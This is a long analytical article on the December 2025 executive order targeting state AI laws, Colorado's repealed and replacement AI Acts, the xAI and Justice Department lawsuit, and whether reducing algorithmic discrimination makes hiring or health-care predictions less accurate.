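# "Truthful outputs" and "woke AI" in the executive order that created the DOJ AI Litigation Task Force

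## The December 2025 order and the Colorado law it names

On December 11, 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state regulation of artificial intelligence. In it he told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He argued largely on economic grounds that fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies down. He also claimed that some state laws push AI systems into giving false or ideologically altered answers, and he named one such law, Colorado's 2024 ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

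Colorado repealed that law in May 2026, before any company had to obey it, and replaced it with a narrower one. The federal argument remains, and judging it takes a fairly close reading of the order and the repealed law, because much depends on what Trump left undefined and what Colorado's legislators actually required.

### What the order directs

Section 1 of the White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three complaints against state regulation: a patchwork of rules is hard on start-ups, state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. Under the complaint about bias, Trump wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", because companies must keep protected groups from suffering any "differential treatment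 or impact". He presented this as a possibility and gave no example of a false result. His quotation from the law also omits the word "unlawful", which comes just before "differential treatment or impact" in Colorado's text.

Section 3 creates the Task Force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2, which is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its lawyers may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict.

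Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones and those the Task Force should take up. At a minimum, the list must include laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Section 1 says "may even force", but section 4 refers to laws that *require* the alteration, as though some certainly do.

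The order's section on state funding also makes a state with a law on the Commerce list ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for some money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, through which Congress funds high-speed internet. The restriction covers non-deployment money, which is for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money.

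In Section 7 of the order, Trump gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a consumer-protection statute, applies to AI models. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws that require alterations to truthful outputs. The reasoning is roughly that a company misleads its customers if it alters a model's true answer. On this view, a state that requires the alteration is requiring something federal law forbids, so the state law must give way. Trump told the chairman to explain when this happens, without asking him whether it ever does.

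Everything in that chain depends on the phrase "truthful outputs", which the order does not define. In context, it seems to mean whatever a model would produce if no state law required a change. That reading assumes the conclusion, since an unaltered output would count as truthful even if nobody had checked it against the facts. A chatbot's statement about a historical date is fairly easy to check, but it is less obvious how to check a score that ranks job applicants, and Colorado's law mainly concerned scores of that kind.

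### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch and cannot void a state law. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and courts extend that supremacy to regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. A president's policy preference does not have that status. The Task Force may therefore choose to challenge a law because it is inconsistent with section 2, but in court its lawyers still have to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law.

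The order's drafters evidently knew this. They called for a national standard made "with the Congress", and section 8 assigns two White House advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reported in June 2026 that federal legislation had stalled while states kept passing narrower bills. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lattof, 2026), by a nonpartisan legislative analyst in Colorado, relays the view of experts convened by the National Conference of State Legislatures that the order creates administrative obstacles for states, and that litigation over it is likely and could affect whether its preemption of state law is enforceable.

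Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the Task Force in a one-page memo to all department employees, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* identifies her as the author. The memo is dated January 9, 2026, one day before the 30-day deadline, and the Department of Justice's *Select Publications* gives the same date. Bondi or a designee chairs the group, the Associate Attorney General is vice chair, and the other members come from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and the department's senior leadership offices. The memo repeats the order's legal grounds and its complaint about a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes, but it does not mention truthful outputs, ideological bias or Colorado.

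The Commerce list was due on March 11, 2026, but its publication remains unconfirmed. Some wiki-style sites state that Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission both acted that day. They are wrong about the Commission, whose own record contains only a proposal, dated July 1, 2026. The sites may have assumed that both agencies met the deadline. Publication of the list matters because the loss of broadband money depends on it. It also starts the 90 days that section 6 gives the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

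### Colorado's 2024 Act

The Colorado law named in the order, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dealt with AI used in "consequential decisions". These were decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms. A system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one.

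The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person or group on the basis of an actual or perceived protected trait. The protected traits were race, color, ethnicity, national origin, sex, reproductive health, age, disability, genetic information, religion, veteran status, limited proficiency in English, and any other classification that state or federal law protects.

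"Treatment" means treating people differently, as when an employer rejects women because they are women. "Impact" refers to what American lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule or practice that is neutral on its face has worse results for one protected group than for another, regardless of intent.

A hypothetical retailer in Denver buys a résumé-screening tool from a software company. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, marking people down for gaps in their employment, and the retailer interviews everyone who scores above 70. Two hundred men and two hundred women apply. Eighty of the men but only 50 of the women score above 70, mostly because more of the women took time out to raise children. Nobody programmed the tool to consider sex, but the result is a disparate impact. If existing discrimination law forbids it, it is also algorithmic discrimination.

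The Act calls the software company the developer and the retailer the deployer. Each had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. That phrase comes from negligence law, and it requires less than a guarantee of equal results. A company that completed the Act's required paperwork was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise.

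The law required the software company to tell the retailer what kind of data it had trained the tool on, how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done about any it found. If the company learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The retailer had to run a risk-management program and complete a written impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. The assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its performance, whether it posed a risk of discrimination and what the retailer had done to reduce that risk. Firms with fewer than fifty employees were exempt from much of this if they met certain conditions. A rejected applicant was entitled to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal, with human review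 where technically feasible.

None of these provisions required a developer to give anyone a particular score. Pressure on outputs came indirectly, through the duty of care and the expectation that companies would reduce the risks they found. Our retailer could respond to the 80–50 split in several ways. It could ask the software company to stop counting employment gaps, which would change the scores. It could also have a manager reread the rejected résumés, changing only the decisions. Trump's phrase about altered outputs fits only the first response, and the Act left the choice to the company.

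Three smaller provisions bear on the federal complaint. The definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". So the retailer could have used AI to find more women and invite them to apply. The exemption refers to widening the pool and does not mention choosing among the people in it. Critics could still object that the state permitted one kind of group-conscious practice while policing others.

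The second concerns chatbots. The legislators excluded from the high-risk category any technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language, provided that it operates under a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. Read literally, this apparent condition on what a chatbot may say had almost no effect, because the exclusion did not apply to a chatbot that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other chatbot was never high-risk to begin with. For ordinary chatbots, a separate rule required disclosure that the user was dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious. Finally, the Act imposed no obligation that would adversely affect anyone's freedom of speech under the federal or state constitution, though a company relying on this exemption had to show that it qualified.

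### What Colorado changed in 2026

LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) recounts that Colorado first delayed the start of the 2024 Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

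The new Act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It also removes the term "algorithmic discrimination", along with the diversity exemption. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. The law now covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered fields. The chatbot exclusion now depends on a policy against using the chatbot's content in consequential decisions, rather than a policy about discriminatory or harmful content.

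The Denver retailer must post a notice that it uses the tool and, within thirty days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but she cannot demand correction of the score, because the Act exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and that reviewer must have authority to override the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output. None of these provisions appears to require any model to alter its outputs.

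Discrimination remains illegal. The legislators moved the question back into the state's general discrimination law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and stated explicitly that using an automated tool is no defense. Developers and deployers can both be liable in a discrimination case, each in proportion to its fault. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and that the tool materially influenced the decision. A contract clause that makes one of them cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts is void, and Holland & Knight (2026) recommends an immediate review of AI vendor contracts because of this change. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure and review duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces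 Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies will usually get sixty days to fix a curable problem before any enforcement action.

This changes what the federal argument has to address. Any remaining pressure on the retailer to change its scores comes from discrimination law, which would apply equally to a human recruiter who penalized career breaks, and few people would call that an AI law. The duties in the 2026 Act fit better under the other heading in section 4 of the order, unconstitutional compelled disclosure, which has nothing to do with whether a model's outputs are true. Even so, Sequeira (2026) noted in July, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, that federal officials were still citing the old ban.

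Colorado is still writing the detailed rules. The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and his office filed a draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft sets standards for material influence and meaningful human review, and Byte Back (2026) noted that it would also extend obligations to "midstream" developers. A revised draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional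 violations" while companies adjust.

Adoption of final rules remains unconfirmed as of early December 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says the January 1 start depends on the attorney general finishing them in time, but the Act's effective-date clause contains no such condition. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was still telling privacy professionals in *A view from DC* to prepare for that date.

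## The administration's case and its origins in the "woke AI" order

Trump had blamed diversity policies for inaccurate AI months before he named Colorado. He made the argument in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order he signed on July 23 that applied only to AI the federal government buys. By April 2026, the Justice Department was using similar language to attack a state law on loans, school admissions and jobs.

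### The July order on federal purchases

In the July order, Trump wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". DEI usually refers to programs that try to bring underrepresented groups into workplaces and schools. Trump's definition for AI is much broader. It covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating which races and sexes appear in outputs, using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. Only the first of these is directly about facts, since a model can discuss a concept like systemic racism accurately or inaccurately.

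He gave three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the same incident and names the model as Google's Gemini. Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

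The Gemini images are the best evidence, because anyone can check what the Founding Fathers looked like. The second example is unequal treatment and the third is a strange moral judgment, but neither is a false statement of fact. All three still raise the serious worry that developers can build their own preferences into a model where users cannot see them, so someone who asks for a fact may get a preference instead.

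Trump's "woke AI" order set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty when the evidence is thin or conflicting. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors may meet that transparency requirement by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Read literally, the exception would let a company sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant, though the same principle also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

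New federal contracts for language models must include both principles. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated the principles and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

The White House Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to write guidance and issued it about three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, the day Trump signed the order on state laws. The guidance relies heavily on documents from vendors. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users and a channel for reporting outputs that break the principles. They can also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests.

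Trump wrote in the "woke AI" order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Critics objected that the order itself pressures companies to alter their outputs. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) says that a company afraid of losing federal business might block questions about climate change, or tell its model to treat the president's executive orders as authoritative. The answers would still look neutral. They could also reach the public, since companies build consumer products on the models they sell to agencies. Much money was at stake, since in July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Brennan Center argues that using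 contracts to reward the administration's viewpoint could violate the First Amendment. It made these predictions nine days after the order, and conceded that companies might change their marketing and leave their models alone.

The argument that a buyer may choose what it buys seems right for the product an agency receives, such as a chatbot that must answer questions about veterans' benefits accurately. It seems weaker if officials use a contract to change what a company sells to everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached their speech outside the funded program. xAI's lawyers cite that decision against Colorado, but it also limits what the federal government can ask of xAI.

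The buyer's argument does not help the administration against a state, because the federal government is not the customer when a Denver retailer buys a résumé-screening tool.

### From federal purchases to state laws

On the day Trump signed the July order, the White House also published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. In its section on free speech, the plan recommended removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado's 2024 Act pointed companies to that framework as a model for their risk programs, so removing those references could have influenced how companies looked for discrimination.

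A separate part of the plan recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws. It did not claim that the burdensome rules made models less truthful.

The connection seems to have come from an earlier order on another subject. On April 23, 2025, Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. He argued that employers who fear such liability will consider race to keep their numbers balanced. He also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules and whether the Constitution forbids them.

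In December Trump linked AI to disparate impact, suggesting that a state rule against disparate impact could make an AI model produce false results. His April order on disparate impact was not about AI, and the July order does not mention disparate impact.

A draft of the December order, leaked in November 2025, criticized a California law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and warned that Colorado's law might make companies embed DEI in their models and produce false results. The version Trump signed omits the criticism of California's law and replaces DEI with "ideological bias," but it keeps "false results." Trump also told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, most data-center infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI, so the proposal would leave states, like the federal government, free to choose the AI they buy.

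*President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet the White House published with the order, is blunter. It refers to states' ability to "force AI companies to deceive consumers" and cites the July order as part of Trump's record of promoting truthful AI. It also says that California and Colorado "are considering" making companies censor outputs, although Colorado had enacted its law nineteen months earlier. It is more careful than Trump on one point, saying that the Federal Trade Commission would determine whether laws that embed DEI make companies break federal consumer law, where he had assumed that they do.

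The fact sheet also quotes Trump on "Woke AI", with the aside "Remember Black George Washington?" Gemini's images are a poor example of what state laws do, because no state had ordered them. Google paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024, before Colorado's governor signed the 2024 Act in May. The images show that a developer can distort its own product, which was the concern of the July order, but they are not evidence about a law on hiring and lending.

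### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side fifteen days later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first step in court against state regulation of AI. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) sets out one constitutional claim. It argues that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

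The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces a key passage from the department's complaint. With the press release, it gives an argument that runs as follows:

1. The 2024 Act makes companies guard against disparities between groups even when nobody intended to discriminate.
2. AI outputs "inevitably include disparities", and companies must correct them before any court has found them unlawful.
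3. Companies that fear liability will therefore adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
4. Calibrating by group means treating individuals differently because of race or sex, and a state that coerces companies into doing so is itself denying equal protection.
5. The state also exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity, so it permits unequal treatment when it approves of the purpose.

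Suppose the Denver software company responds to the retailer's lopsided interview list by adding five points to every woman's score. A woman who scored 67 now gets an interview, but a man with the same score does not. If Colorado's law pressured the company to do this, the man has a real grievance against the state. Courts uphold racial classifications only when they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the test for sex classifications is only somewhat easier to pass.

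The argument has respectable support. xAI's lawyers point out that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed the Act, complained at the time that it regulated results "regardless of intent". In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters after New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a promotion exam because its results differed by race. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact laws are compatible with equal protection.

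The third step, from liability to calibration, is the weak one. Colorado prohibited only "unlawful" disparities, and under ordinary employment law a company can often defend a practice that has unequal results by showing that the job requires it. The retailer could also stop counting employment gaps for men and women alike. A careful employer would avoid adding points for women, because federal law has forbidden adjusting employment-test scores by race or sex since 1991. The 2024 Act expressly left companies free to comply with federal law.

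The department could answer that dropping employment gaps as a factor *because* they hurt women is also a decision based on sex. This is the central dispute, and it predates AI. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it warned against racial quotas but said officials may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools. On that reasoning, one new rule for all applicants is legally much safer than a bonus for some of them.

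The department's argument about the diversity exemption is stronger, though it overstates the exemption's scope. The press release describes the exemption as covering "discriminatory algorithms", not just efforts to widen a pool. Still, a company that showed a job advertisement only to women might be widening its pool by treating men worse.

None of these five steps depends on an output being false. In the press release, Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, referred to "laws like Colorado's that force AI models to produce false results". Trump had been more tentative, writing "may even force". Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the Civil Rights Division, spoke of "woke DEI ideology". The department's summary of its allegations does not mention falsity. A reference to it elsewhere in the complaint would change little, because the man with 67 points would have the same grievance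 even if the adjusted scores predicted job performance better than the original scores.

The department also had a procedural reason to plead equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join equal protection cases when the Attorney General certifies that they are of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department join on that ground the day it asked.

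### xAI's free-speech claim

xAI also pleads equal protection, along with vagueness and two claims about interstate commerce, but it leads with the First Amendment. Its lawyers argue that a developer expresses itself when it selects training data, rewards some answers over others and writes a system prompt. They compare this to a social media company deciding which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in 2024. If Colorado makes xAI change those choices, they say, it is compelling the company to speak. They add that users have their own right to receive what Grok, xAI's model, would otherwise have told them. A second speech claim attacks the disclosures about discrimination that the Act required from developers.

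The Justice Department cites the diversity exemption as evidence that the state permits discrimination. xAI instead cites it as evidence of viewpoint discrimination, because the law exempts disparities that serve diversity but not other disparities. Viewpoint discrimination would normally require Colorado to satisfy strict scrutiny, and xAI says the state cannot do so because civil-rights laws already prohibit intentional discrimination.

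Truth is much more prominent in this complaint. xAI describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and says the Act would make developers produce "progressive ideology instead of the truth". It predicts that users would lose "statistically accurate explanations" that risk bad outcomes for protected groups. Its lawyers quote Trump's sentence about false results twice, as background. But when they argue the speech claim, they give no example of a true answer that Colorado would have made Grok change.

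Their examples of bias come from ordinary chatbot conversations. In one, a blogger asked four models whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Only Grok said to drive. xAI's lawyers attribute the other answers to "eco-bias", but a reasoning error about where the car has to be would explain them equally well.

The speech theory applies even if Grok is wrong. To show how developers shape a model, xAI's lawyers describe a hypothetical developer in Oklahoma City who trains a model to prefer a local basketball star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, to Denver's Nikola Jokić. Under their theory, the First Amendment protects that choice and would also protect a "politically correct" model. Their claim is broader than Trump's, but it fits awkwardly with his language about truthful outputs. If outputs express a developer's values, then an unaltered output is one company's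 judgment, and the state does wrong by interfering with that judgment, whether or not it is true.

The claim is also limited in practice because xAI's consumer terms forbid using Grok to make important decisions about people's jobs, credit or housing. Its business terms don't expressly forbid this, so the case mostly concerns companies that use Grok for work like the Denver retailer's. xAI sued only over developers' duties, while the passage quoted from the Justice Department's complaint is about deployers.

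### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause the case. The latest activity on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, which runs to November 16, 2026, was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Crenshaw expected those rules only shortly before January 1, 2027, which would put xAI's deadline in late January. Chung also barred Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on that request. The bar extends to replacement laws passed in the same legislative session, and its wording is not limited to xAI. So the 2026 Act may take effect in January without the attorney general being able to enforce it.

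EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the 2026 Act removed many of the challenged provisions, which may make some or all of the claims moot. The Justice Department's claim seems more likely to be moot than xAI's, because the duty of care and the diversity exemption are both gone. xAI could still apply its objection to compelled disclosure to the new notice and explanation requirements.

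In August, the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Whether it reused its Colorado argument there is unconfirmed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only one claim by xAI, on free speech.

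## Does avoiding discrimination make an AI output false?

Critics of the "false results" claim mainly argue that discriminatory outputs are usually inaccurate, so a company that removes the discrimination improves its system. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), a nonprofit, told the Federal Trade Commission in July that bias is "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". The administration's strongest reply is that groups sometimes actually differ in the outcome a system predicts, and a company that hides the difference makes its system worse.

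Avoiding discrimination can make an AI output false, but it doesn't always. Whether a state law has that effect depends largely on why results differ between groups and on what the law requires a company to do about the difference.

### Which outputs can be true or false

The phrase "truthful outputs" fits some AI outputs much better than others. Suppose the Denver retailer's résumé tool reports that an applicant worked at a hardware store from 2019 to 2023. That is a statement of fact, and someone could check it by calling the store.

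A facial-recognition match is also a statement of fact, because the shopper at the door either is or is not the person in the photograph. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cite the Commission's own case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The Commission found that Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and faulted the company for not testing the matches' accuracy. A wrong match is false no matter whom it harms, so the critics' answer is plainly right for outputs like these.

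The résumé tool might also predict that an applicant has a 70% chance of staying for a year. If she leaves after a month, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, since it implied a 30% chance that she would leave before the year was up. To test the tool, the retailer would have to check whether about 70% of all the applicants given that prediction stayed for a year. Statisticians call predictions that pass this test well calibrated.

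A ranking is correct only relative to some standard, and two applicants might swap places if the retailer cared more about punctuality than sales. A decision to interview someone is neither true nor false because it doesn't describe anything, though it can be unwise, illegal, or based on a false belief.

Colorado's 2024 Act covered "any content, decision, prediction, or recommendation" that a company used to make a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. Its duty of care therefore didn't apply to a chatbot's answer to a student's question about the Founding Fathers. The duty did cover a false employment date on an applicant's record, but in that case the Act promoted accuracy by letting rejected applicants correct wrong personal data.

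The Act mostly put pressure on scores, rankings and decisions, which are hard to call truthful or untruthful. The administration can avoid this problem by talking about accuracy instead of truthfulness. The Federal Trade Commission did so in its July 2026 proposal, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, describes as a theory of "accuracy suppression". A retailer that buys a tool to find good workers has a legitimate complaint if a state makes the tool worse at finding them, even if no one would call the new scores false.

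### Two hundred applicants

Whether reducing a disparity makes a tool less accurate depends on where the disparity came from. Suppose the retailer's tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It is correct each time it passes someone who can do the job or rejects someone who cannot.

In a hypothetical example, a faulty hiring tool screens 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in each group are able to do the job. The tool passes 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are able, and 25 from group B, of whom 20 are able. It judges 80 people correctly in group A but only 65 in group B, for a total of 145 out of 200. The gap is caused by a feature that lowers group B's scores without predicting performance, perhaps a penalty for career breaks. When the software company removes that feature, group B's figures match group A's, and the total number of correct judgments rises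 to 160.

The retailer could easily have missed the fault, because 80% of the people who passed in each group were able. A manager who looked only at those people would not have seen that the tool had turned away 30 able people from group B and only 10 from group A.

Now suppose the screen is perfect, and 50 of the 100 people in group A can do the job but only 25 of the 100 in group B can, perhaps because fewer people in group B have had the relevant training. The tool passes exactly those 75 people, so all 200 judgments are correct. If the company has to equalize the pass rates, it can pass 25 people from group B who can't do the job or reject 25 from group A who can. Either choice reduces the number of correct judgments to 175. Passing any equal number between 25 and 50 from each group also produces 25 mistakes.

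| Screen | Group A passed (able) | Group B passed (able) | Correct judgments out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty screen | 50 (40) | 25 (20) | 145 |
| Faulty screen after the company removes the bad feature | 50 (40) | 50 (40) | 160 |
| Perfect screen | 50 (50) | 25 (25) | 200 |
| Perfect screen with 25 more passed from group B | 50 (50) | 50 (25) | 175 |

The critics are right about the faulty screen, and the administration is right about the perfect one. Both screens pass 50 people from group A and 25 from group B, so nobody can tell whether the gap is an error without evidence about who can do the job.

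The method of closing the gap also matters. Removing the bad feature improved the faulty screen. Suppose the company instead keeps that feature and passes 25 more people from group B, chosen at random from those it had rejected. On average, 10 of them would be able and 15 would not, so correct judgments would fall from 145 to about 140. The administration is therefore right that balancing the numbers can make a tool worse, even when the original gap was a mistake.

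The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" Black applicants. If the applicants are alike in everything that matters to a landlord, the system is faulty, and correcting it does not make it less accurate. The example does not cover applicants who differ in ways that matter to a landlord.

The group also argues that AI systems cannot reliably forecast human behavior. This addresses the question at least indirectly, since it would mean there is little accuracy to lose by avoiding discrimination. As a general rule for hiring or lending, that seems too hasty to me, because a weak forecast can still be useful.

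It does give a reason not to treat scores as truths, because no real hiring tool is close to perfect, and a gap in a poor tool's scores is weak evidence of a real difference between groups.

### When a system predicts the wrong thing

The applicant example assumes that everyone agrees on what "able" means and can measure it. In practice, a developer trains a system to predict something in the records and hopes this is close enough to what the customer wants.

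*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

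The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest the reasons may include barriers to care and distrust of the health system.

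The score estimated cost accurately, but its errors in estimating need consistently put Black patients at a disadvantage. The researchers trained new models to predict different outcomes, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Someone who defined accuracy as predicting cost would say the change made the software less accurate, but a hospital trying to find its sickest patients would probably prefer the second model. The choice is less obvious for a hospital that mainly wants to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a program partly meant to reduce it.

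They also ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used race to make the swaps, so the retrained model is a better guide to what a developer could do in practice.

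Hiring tools can have the same problem. If the retailer's tool learned from past managers' choices, it predicts which applicants those managers would have picked, and they may not have picked the best workers. A law that led the software company to choose a better target for the tool to predict would change the tool's outputs and make them more useful.

### What recent studies find

Recent research suggests that making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy, but doesn't always. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property-tax assessments, explains why many researchers expect a trade-off. If the most accurate model is less accurate for some groups than for others, and developers cannot improve it for the worst-served group, they can equalize the errors only by making it worse for the other groups. But sometimes they can improve it for the worst-served group. The study cites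 earlier projects in which researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

The trade-off is easier to see when developers adjust a model's predictions after training. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) tested one such method on three datasets, including COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants. One measure was the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, like the gap in pass rates between groups A and B. Several versions of the method narrowed that gap while keeping accuracy competitive, but accuracy often fell more sharply when the method handled several protected traits at once. Accuracy in such tests means agreement with the recorded outcome. For COMPAS, that outcome is usually a new arrest, which is an imperfect measure of whether someone committed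 a crime.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen language models as résumé screeners. It used a method that economists had applied to human employers, in which they submit matched applications that signal different races or sexes and compare the responses. It tested each model on more than 24,000 paired job postings. Among OpenAI's models, a 2023 model favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onward favored women or showed no gap.

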